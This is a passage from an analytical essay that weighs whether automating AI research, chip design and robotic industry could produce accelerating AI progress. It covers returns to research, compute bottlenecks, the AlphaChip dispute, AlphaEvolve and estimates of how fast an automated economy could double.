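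Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. On a fixed stock of chips, AI would then stop improving, however good its algorithms became. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their runs were getting larger and such algorithms were the most profitable. If their stock of chips stopped growing, they would look for different algorithms. We can't infer from the historical record how many of those exist, because the number of chips has grown throughout.

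### When experiments need chips

The strongest objection to a software-only explosion is that research also needs experiments, which run on chips. The ratio behind *r* is calculated as if researchers produced all the progress, although their computing power grew at the same time. Suppose that researchers and compute contributed equally and that both grew at the same rate. If the ratio is 1.5 and the company's supply of experiments then stops growing, only the researchers' half of the effect remains, and *r* falls to 0.75.

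This calculation assumes that thought can replace experiments to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. The inputs are complements when the elasticity is below 1, so a shortage of either eventually limits output, and substitutes when it is above 1, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

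The table applies this to a company with a fixed amount of experimental compute. It uses a standard formula that initially gives researchers and compute equal weight, and sets today's pace to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 10 times the researchers | Pace with 1,000 times the researchers | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
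| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

Having a thousand times as many researchers can't do much more than double the pace if the elasticity is 0.5, but it makes the pace 266 times as fast if the elasticity is 2. The elasticity therefore matters far more than small differences in *r*.

In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from changes in their relative price. Tadepalli reports that the estimates range from zero to values at which the two are substitutes, which covers nearly every possible answer to the objection. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

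The answer depends on what counts as a useful experiment. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' time, and AI companies now use far more of it per researcher. If any computation counts as an experiment, the companies seem to have replaced researchers' time with computing power, which suggests that one can substitute for the other. But if a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest training runs, each experiment has become more expensive, because the runs grew faster than computing power got cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that research needs both inputs together. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute.

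The size of experiment needed also determines whether better software can relieve the shortage. If small models are enough to test the filter that skips text a model has already learned, every gain in efficiency lets the company test more filters on the same chips. Forethought makes this argument in reply to the objection, noting that past algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute that experiments need. In the best case, the number of experiments the company can run grows as fast as the AI workforce, and *r* doesn't need to be adjusted. But if testing a filter takes most of the company's chips for months, the company can run only a few such tests a year, however many AI researchers it has.

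The history of AI gives some evidence against the strictest version of the objection. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. These figures cover different periods, but they suggest that companies have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments at the size of the largest training runs. Algorithms kept improving anyway, so smaller experiments must have been useful, although they too may have had to grow to stay informative.

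Companies still behave as if experiments were very valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all the rest to experiments. Research compute is now also used to run AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share it used for its own coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, each agent a company adds leaves less compute for the agents' experiments.

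Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which an AI company would give its teams random amounts of researcher time and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they also propose a much cheaper version, in which the company asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR's finding of no significant bottlenecks at Anthropic can't replace such a test because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public report, and the company keeps getting more chips.

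### Limits on parallel work

An AI company with all the computing power it wants for experiments could still be unable to use a million new researchers. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have achieved no more than one. The exponent λ is supposed to account for this duplication. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a constant exponent isn't enough, because even if λ is as low as 0.1, the equation allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers at once.

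Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, uses the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. A simulator of the production line might let them test many changes at once, but someone has to develop the simulator first. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In AI research, an example is software that lets many agents work on a project without interfering with each other.

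At any moment, then, there is a limit to how many researchers can do useful work, but research can raise it. What happens after full automation depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the growing AI workforce, the test of *r* works as before. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. In Trammell's model, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one.

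Unlike a human recruit, a new copy of an AI researcher knows everything its predecessor knew, needs no training period, and can share its code and notes with the other copies immediately. Trammell therefore expects automation to raise the limit a great deal at first. AI might also develop better research judgment much faster than people can, in which case progress wouldn't depend only on the number of researchers. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

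There is little evidence yet on where the limit lies. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed experiments with groups of agents and found that extra agents help solve many problems sooner. They help much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. This is a serious problem for the software loop if progress depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs. But the most famous recent case seems to contradict his finding. Many people credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations.

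Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same fixed period to work on a well-defined task, such as making a small language model cheaper to train. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before its agents start duplicating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that number. Fixing the period separates the limits on parallel work from the gradual exhaustion of good ideas, two effects that the historical estimates of *r* combine.

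### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

The test of *r* also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, if an AI can't do part of the research at all, running a million copies of it won't get that part done.

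Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and describes AI with two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI already does. Unusually, he counts doing the same task better as efficiency. He shows that an explosion on fixed chips needs both to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other.

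Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. The company's human researchers can then all work on the remaining 10%, which gets ten times as much human attention as before. Research can therefore go at most ten times as fast, however little compute the AI needs for each task. This limit rises if AI learns to do more of the tasks. But if each task still takes as much compute as before, the company has to spread the same chips over more work and doesn't have enough AI labor to reach the higher limit.

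Efficiency and capability each have their own *r*, which has to be above 1. Tadepalli's *r* for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's test that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still have to do. These figures give an *r* of 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

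He then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible ranges of all his inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

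This improves on the single ratio, but the result for capability depends on whether progress on METR's tasks reflects progress on real research. In September 2026, Naam used OpenAI's internal data to argue that the two differ widely. He estimated that its models could do research tasks of about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate, while METR's tests put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at three hours for the same rate. The gap alone wouldn't affect Tadepalli's estimate, which uses only the horizon's growth. But Naam also found that July's results were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. If AI's horizon on research tasks was hardly growing, capability might be the weak point after all. OpenAI's later figures make this less likely, since the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

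Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to answer the objection about experiments. It errs in the other direction too, because an AI with better research judgment than any human would only make an automated task cheaper in the model.

### How strong the loop is now

The estimates of *r* apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback loop, in which AI mostly helps people, is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

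They assume that doubling total research effort doubles the efficiency of the algorithms, which amounts to an *r* of 1. Doubling efficiency should raise the index as much as doubling training compute, which has historically added about 4.5 points. For efficiency to double again, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point has to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Nobody had shown conclusively that the earlier model made engineers faster. In a survey before the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate,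 which would make the true figure lower still. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to indispensable, and the most recent points may have added more.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but thinks OpenAI's data suggest this isn't close. He argues that diminishing returns would remain even then, so full autonomy wouldn't be enough for a runaway loop. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view from research spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably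 getting harder to find.

One reply is that the loop is getting stronger quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. The models of 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Noahpinion quotes, expects a sudden jump. AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem three years later, and Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, in which persistence turns up many easy gains that people have missed. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because testing an idea in AI research can require training a large model, which checking a proof does not.

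The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, Naam and Tadepalli all date from before November 5, when METR published its finding of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. That finding undercuts one of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign yet of an acceleration, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining. On METR's figures, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If research effort rose by the same factor over the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, each point added only about 3%. The true figure is probably higher, because part of Anthropic's progress comes from larger training runs, so research must have sped up by more than 1.7 times to speed up overall progress that much. But each point would have to add several times as much to reach 15%.

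METR's data also come from a company whose stock of chips was growing. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing faster than its models' abilities. METR argues that training compute wasn't the cause, but its argument doesn't rule out a contribution from extra compute for experiments or for running AI researchers.

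## Hardware design: how AI that designs chips would speed up AI

If a shortage of computing power holds back the software loop, better chips would ease that shortage. A chip that does twice as many calculations for the same money and electricity lets a company run twice as many experiments, and existing factories can often make it. AI that designed such chips would then have more computing power to design the next ones.

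The gains arrive more slowly than gains from software, because a better chip design helps only once a factory has made the chips. If every chip made from today on were twice as good as planned, the world would have 1.7 times as much AI computing power after a year as it otherwise would, because the total would grow 5.6-fold instead of 3.3-fold.

### From an idea to a finished layout

A chip's *architecture* is the plan of which parts it has and how they communicate. An engineer might change it to move data from memory to the chip's calculating units faster. Architects test such a plan on a software model of the chip, using the AI workloads they expect it to handle. They have to guess at these workloads because chips take years to design, as Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.

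Engineers then write a *circuit description*, which is code that specifies what the chip does with its data at each tick of its clock. They call this register-transfer-level (RTL) code and often write it in a language called Verilog.

*Verification* checks that the circuit does what its specification demands. *BEHAVE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for verification, describes a common method in which engineers write a separate reference model, feed the same inputs to the model and the circuit, and investigate every difference between the outputs. Companies spend a lot of time on verification because a bug that survives until manufacture is very expensive. *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* (2026) cites industry surveys in which verification takes more than half of the design cycle on average, and *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents for chip design, puts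 the share at over 60%.

*Physical layout* comes next. Software converts the RTL into a list of components and connections, and engineers decide where everything goes. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes months of trial and error, in which designers wait up to 72 hours for their tools to evaluate a single layout. If signals still arrive too late, the RTL engineers may have to change the circuit. When the layout passes every check, the company sends it to the factory, which is called tape-out.

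All of this happens on computers, but the rest of hardware research can't be done entirely that way. *Process research*, at manufacturers such as TSMC, looks for ways to make smaller and more efficient transistors. Researchers can simulate some of this work, but they still have to test it on real silicon. *Equipment design*, at companies such as ASML, develops the machines that print the circuits. In 2006, ASML shipped its first prototypes of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only around 2019.

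The delays in this table are rough estimates for today's methods. Each is measured from a successful result to when new chips are in use in data centers.

| Step | Digital? | How people check a result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Simulated performance on expected workloads | Three to four years |
| Circuit description | Yes | Comparison with a reference model | Two to three years |
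| Verification | Yes | Simulation and mathematical proof | Two to three years |
| Physical layout | Yes | Timing, power and area estimates from design tools | About two years |
| Process research | Partly | Test wafers | Several years |
| Equipment design | Partly | Prototype machines, then factory trials | Five years to over a decade |

### From the finished layout to a working data center

After tape-out, the factory makes masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and builds the chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A wafer usually spends three months or more in the factory. Engineers then test the first chips, and if they find a serious bug, they have to correct the layout and have the factory make new chips. Once the design works, the factory has to produce a large stock of chips, which Forethought expects to take many months. Other firms package the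 chips with memory, build them into servers and install them in a data center with enough electricity and cooling.

Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), give an idea of the total delay. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), some layouts for Trillium, the sixth generation, reached tape-out in October 2022. Google made Trillium generally available to cloud customers 26 months later, in December 2024. Google may have used the chips itself before then, but the delay still looks longer than Forethought's "many months".

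If AI cut the design work for such a chip from two years to one week, the time from idea to cloud customer would fall from about 50 months to 26. A hundredfold speed-up in design would therefore only halve the total. Designers could also fit the chip to more recent AI models and wouldn't have to guess so far ahead.

The delay also depends on what has improved. Forethought points out that a factory can often start printing a new design straight away. A better ASML machine helps only after ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. A company in a hurry would therefore work first on designs that existing factories can make. Building more factories, by contrast, depends on physical work.

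### AlphaChip and its critics

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known and most disputed attempt to automate one of these steps. It does floorplanning, the part of physical layout that decides where the large components of a circuit block go. A chip has dozens of such blocks. For a single block, a thousand clusters of components on a grid with a thousand cells have more than 10^2,500 possible arrangements, compared with about 10^360 for the board game Go.

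Mirhoseini and colleagues treated floorplanning as a game. A neural network places the large components, mostly memory, one at a time on the grid. A conventional algorithm then fits clusters of logic gates around them, and the program scores the whole layout:

reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion is high where too many wires pass through the same area, and density is high where components are too crowded. The network is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a reward only when the layout is complete. After training on up to 20 other blocks for 48 hours, it could lay out a new block in under six hours.

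The researchers compared AlphaChip's layouts with those of human experts for five TPU blocks. AlphaChip's worst timing error was smaller on all five, but the sum of its timing errors was larger on three, and its layouts used less power on only three. The researchers called its layouts "superior or comparable" to those produced by people, which seems fair given the mixed results.

Google's later claims are bolder. Goldie and colleagues describe a test in May 2020 in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where each came from. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in its TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium and 7 in a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls these layouts "superhuman" and says the chip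 company MediaTek has extended the method for its own most advanced chips.

Other researchers couldn't get such good results. A different team at Google concluded in 2022 that AlphaChip did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes to a layout and mostly keeps those that improve it. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Igor Markov, who had worked on the 2022 study, then published a critical review of the evidence.

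Goldie and colleagues replied that Cheng's group had not run their method as published. The group had skipped the training on other blocks, which they compared to judging a Go program without training it on any games. They said the group had also used a twentieth as many of the jobs that collect experience for the network and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on older chip technologies. They added that an internal committee had declined to publish the Google study because the data did not support its claims. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated the complaints and let the paper stand with an addendum.

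Cheng and colleagues ran new tests to answer these objections, in a revision that passed peer review in December 2025. They started from the trained network that Google had released in 2024, raised the number of collecting jobs from 26 to 256, doubled the suggested length of training and added designs in a more modern 7-nanometer technology. Simulated annealing got the best score in six of nine test cases, and a version of AlphaChip did in the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, though AlphaChip had smaller total timing errors in six. On the larger designs, human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of six cases. For one of these designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, annealing about 900, and a commercial tool fewer than three.

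They also found that the score only weakly predicted the final results among 30 fairly good layouts of one design. The correlation between the ranking by score and the ranking by final results was 0.40 for wire length and only 0.09 for total timing errors, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 no relation. An AI can therefore get much better scores without designing a much better chip.

People on both sides have something to gain. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, the academic tool that AlphaChip beat in the original paper. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Goldie and Mirhoseini now run a company that benefits from AlphaChip's reputation. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction as of November 2025. But they could not test Google's own TPU blocks, and it's hard to believe that Google would keep putting poor layouts into a multibillion-dollar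 product to protect a research paper.

AlphaChip is probably useful at Google, but the claim that it generally beats the best alternatives looks weak. Even if Google is right, AlphaChip's effect on AI progress is unclear, because Google reports shorter wires and faster design but gives no figure for how much more AI work the finished chips do.

### AlphaEvolve, one system for software and circuits

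Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on code, so people can use it to improve both AI software and chips. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of artificial evolution in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

AlphaEvolve's gains in software were modest. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, which made a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut their training time by 1%. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centers. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

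The hardware result was smaller. AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog code for a heavily optimized arithmetic circuit to remove some unnecessary bits. The change passed verification, and Google put it into an upcoming TPU. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software for turning Verilog into logic gates made the same saving independently, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. The delay was also much longer than for software, because Google could use the faster kernel in its next training run but couldn't use the circuit until the whole chip was finished.

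A year later, Google made stronger claims. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to optimize the design of its next TPUs. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says the system proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. Google published no measurements with this claim, so outsiders can't judge how much better the circuit is.

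AlphaEvolve shows that one system can work on both algorithm design and hardware design, as long as an automatic test can score the result. The two abilities therefore seem less separate, at least for circuits written as code.

### Agents that design and verify circuits

Most other research on AI for chip design now uses language models much as coding agents do. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* describes circuit description and verification as the most mature area. A typical agent writes RTL code and runs it through a compiler, which quickly rejects syntax errors. The agent then simulates the circuit and traces any wrong output back to its cause, which is slower but catches deeper mistakes.

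Published scores depend heavily on the test. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA reported that their agent VerilogCoder solved 94% of the short Verilog exercises in one benchmark. The same year, NVIDIA released CVDP, a harder benchmark of 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models produced correct code on the first attempt at most 34% of the time, and had particular trouble reusing or verifying existing circuits. AI models have become much better at programming since then, so today's scores are probably higher. The gap between the two benchmarks still shows that success on small exercises doesn't mean an agent can work on a real chip.

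Agents can also learn from their attempts if a computer can score them, but scoring a circuit is difficult. Two correct circuits may give the same answer after different numbers of clock ticks, and a test that compares them tick by tick would fail one of them. In *BEHAVE*, the agent writes a model of what the circuit should do that accepts any timing the specification allows. The training tasks come from public programs, and the agent looks for new ones in areas where it is weak. The method doesn't need an existing circuit to compare with, which is useful because chip companies keep most of their circuit designs secret.

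Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct circuit. Chip specifications are often long documents in ordinary language, and they can be ambiguous about unusual sequences of commands. *Autoformalizing Memory Specifications with Agents* addresses this problem for memory chips by using agents to turn the written specification into a formal model. If the formal model is wrong, a circuit could pass every test and still be faulty.

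Other agents help with smaller parts of the work. In architecture, the agents in *DS2SC-Agent* (2026) turn specifications into software models that imitate a component's behavior and delays. In *Back to the Future* (2026), agents run design tools to answer engineers' questions during verification, such as which file defines a signal or whether a memory is wide enough. These jobs are useful, but none amounts to taking a leading AI chip from the first idea to tape-out.

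### Companies that want to close the loop

Some companies now present chip design as a route to self-improving AI. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded one of them in 2025. Ricursive Intelligence (2025) announced that it would use AI to design better chips, which would then help to produce better AI. A few months later, investors including NVIDIA valued it at $4 billion. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted that the company then had no commercial chip or public benchmarks. The article also mentions Unconventional AI, which raised $475 million for a related idea before it had a product.

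In October 2026, Goldie said that a company has to be extremely selective when a chip takes a year or two to design, but that custom chips would make sense for many more uses if design took a week. Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Ricursive optimizes a whole chip at once, whereas engineers usually divide it into blocks. The company's founders say this produces more complex patterns, including wavy layouts, but they haven't yet shared the details.

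It isn't clear how much of the design work that week would cover. In its launch announcement, Ricursive promised to speed up every stage of the design process. But etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* reports that the company competes with established design software only in the stages that follow architecture, RTL and verification. If that is right, the slowest part of the process would not get faster.

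Ricursive has since published one test result, for programming rather than chip design. In November 2026 it released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the language model in its design platform, with a reported score of 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score is impressive for a model that cost $32 million to develop, but it is at best indirect evidence that Ricursive can design better chips. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* nonetheless presents the model as an AI that can design chips from scratch.

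### Why hardware research has such high measured returns

The case for a powerful chip-technology loop rests more on the history of chips than on these early systems. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the number of transistors on a chip with the industry's research effort. From 1971 to 2014, the transistor count doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors, so *r* is about 5. A similar calculation based on productivity gives an *r* of only 0.32 for the US economy as a whole.

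The economists use chips as an example of ideas getting harder to find, because keeping chips improving at the same pace took 18 times as much research. That is compatible with a high *r*, because the research led to chips with millions of times as many transistors.

An *r* of 5 overstates what design skill alone would achieve. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That spending also paid for laboratories, equipment and test wafers, so doubling the measured effort meant buying more of these too. If AI supplies only the thinking while everything else stays fixed, the effect is smaller. If thinking accounts for half of the effect, the simple formula used earlier for software experiments gives an *r* of 2.5, still above the threshold of 1 for a fully automated loop. If it accounts for a tenth, *r* is 0.5, which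 is below the threshold. Research budgets also exclude the many billions of dollars chipmakers spent on new factories to turn research results into chips.

Transistor counts also make it hard to estimate the returns to circuit design in particular. The counts grew mainly because manufacturers learned to print smaller transistors, which took process research and better equipment. Architects and circuit designers worked out how to use the extra transistors. An *r* based on transistor counts therefore mostly reflects the part of hardware research that depends on physical experiments. Returns might be much lower for AI that was superb at Verilog but couldn't help with manufacturing.

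Forethought uses a similar figure, about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of all hardware research inputs. It expects the return to thinking alone to be lower but still above 1, and gives the chip-technology loop about a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. That is plausible, but it depends on how much past progress came from thinking, which the historical totals don't separate from other inputs.

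A high *r* also doesn't guarantee fast growth, because hardware cycles are long. In Burtsev's model, a small gain in hardware with an *r* of 5 and a two-year cycle would grow at most about 2.2-fold a year, no faster than one in software with an *r* of 1.5 and a six-month cycle. The hardware and software loops could also strengthen each other. In the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in one sector makes research in others more productive, so automating even a small part of hardware research could matter.

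### Why AI may automate hardware research later

Forethought expects AI to automate hardware research after software research, partly because much of the knowledge is held by specialists at other companies, who pass it on from master to apprentice. An AI company can't easily find out, for example, how an experienced engineer at TSMC adjusts a process that produces too many faulty chips. Hardware research also involves a wider variety of tasks than software research, so automating them all should take longer. And many results require a physical experiment, which gives an AI fewer and slower opportunities to learn.

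These reasons are strong for process research and equipment design, but much weaker for circuits. Circuit designs are written as code (RTL), which simulators can test and mathematical proofs can sometimes show to be correct. A model that has learned to program has many of the skills needed to write it. If *BEHAVE*'s method of making training tasks from public programs works at scale, chip companies' secrecy will matter less. On this view, AI could take over much of circuit design and verification soon after it takes over ordinary programming.

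Circuits still differ from most software in two ways that could slow this down. First, accurate feedback can take days, as with the 72-hour evaluation of a single layout, and AlphaChip's score shows that a quick substitute can be a poor guide to the final chip. Second, a software company can fix a bug in an afternoon, but a chip company may need months to produce a new version, so chip companies will want strong evidence before they rely on AI. Goldie and colleagues say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was outperforming human experts on the team's own measures.

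AI would therefore most likely speed up circuit design and verification soon after software, and process research and equipment design considerably later. Better simulation could narrow that gap. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of chip printing several times faster, so it can now run much larger ones. Such simulations can rule out bad ideas before anyone spends money on a test, but engineers still have to make real wafers to find out whether a new process works.

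## Real-world task skill: physical production and paid work as a starting point

AI could increase the number of chips as well as improve their design. In the chip-production loop, AI controls robots that build and run the factories. In the economic loop, it earns money that pays for chips. These loops depend on different skills, since an AI that can prepare a company's tax return may be no use on a building site.

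### Robots that build more robots

The chip-production loop can grow without new ideas, unlike the software and chip-technology loops. As Forethought argues, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, mines and chip factories, as long as the raw materials last.

The need for human workers currently limits how much of its output an economy can usefully put into growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that new factories are little use to a country with nobody to staff them. The United States therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, the economy could manufacture its own workers and put far more of its output into growth.

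Suppose 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, along with all the mines, power plants and factories that the new robots need. If every robot works on expansion and none breaks down, there are 2,000 after one year, 4,000 after two and about a million after ten. The table shows how much wear and other uses of the robots slow this growth.

| Robots working on expansion | Robots that wear out each year | Growth per year | Robots after ten years |
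|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100% | 1,024,000 |
| All | 10% | 90% | 613,000 |
| Half | 10% | 40% | 29,000 |
| One in five | 10% | 10% | 2,600 |

What the robots spend their time on matters much more here than wear. The last row is close to current practice and hardly amounts to an explosion.

Even in the first row, growth is steady rather than accelerating, because each doubling takes exactly one year. In the terms used for research, *r* is 1, right at the threshold, so a small change could make growth speed up or slow down. If the robots learned enough from each doubling to make the next one 10% quicker, ten doublings would take six and a half years. If poorer ores made each doubling 10% slower, ten doublings would take sixteen years.

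Forethought expects improvements in technology to outweigh the growing scarcity of materials, because innovation has done so until now and robots that do all the work of industry would probably make robot technology at least slightly better. It gives the chip-production loop about an 80% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, the highest of its three loops, and about 90% combined with the other two. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. That seems right about whether growth would eventually accelerate, but growth with an *r* slightly above 1 and doublings of a year or more would still be slow compared with a working software loop.

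### How quickly an automated economy could copy itself

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect the physical expansion to start with AI directing human workers, before there are many robots. They estimate that this could make each worker about twice as productive, roughly the gap between average workers and the best, and that better management could triple productivity again. One reader objected that steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so better instructions would add little there. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The third stage brings machines that build things atom by atom, which exist only in theory.

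For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar ask how long a dollar's worth of factories and equipment takes to produce another dollar's worth of value. They conclude that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking, robots could double in number about once a year, though they expect the first doublings to take a few years. Other products in high demand have grown at comparable rates. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at some point.

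Davidson and Hadshar then ask how much production experience could shorten the doubling time. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, and they calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion, a billion times as many. They estimate, from how costs have fallen with production in other industries, that output must grow by one to five orders of magnitude for doublings to become ten times as fast. By the time there were 100 trillion robots, a doubling would take a few days at the slow end of that range, a few hours in the middle and less than a second at the fast end. The last figure is absurd, which shows that such a long extrapolation is unreliable. They also warn that the calculation ignores factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which might improve more slowly than robots.

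Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of some 400 industries buys from all the others. For example, a steel mill needs ore, coal and electricity, the power plant needs machinery, and the machinery factory needs steel. From these tables and data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could reproduce itself if it consumed nothing. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate.

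Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that technology otherwise stays the same. Labor then costs very little. A robot working around the clock at $30 an hour does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so one that costs $30,000 to build pays for itself in six weeks. He then adds other costs one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times for factories that run on wartime schedules and for factories that never stop.

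| What the calculation includes | Wartime schedules | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 10 months | 6 months |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Plus delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Plus consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

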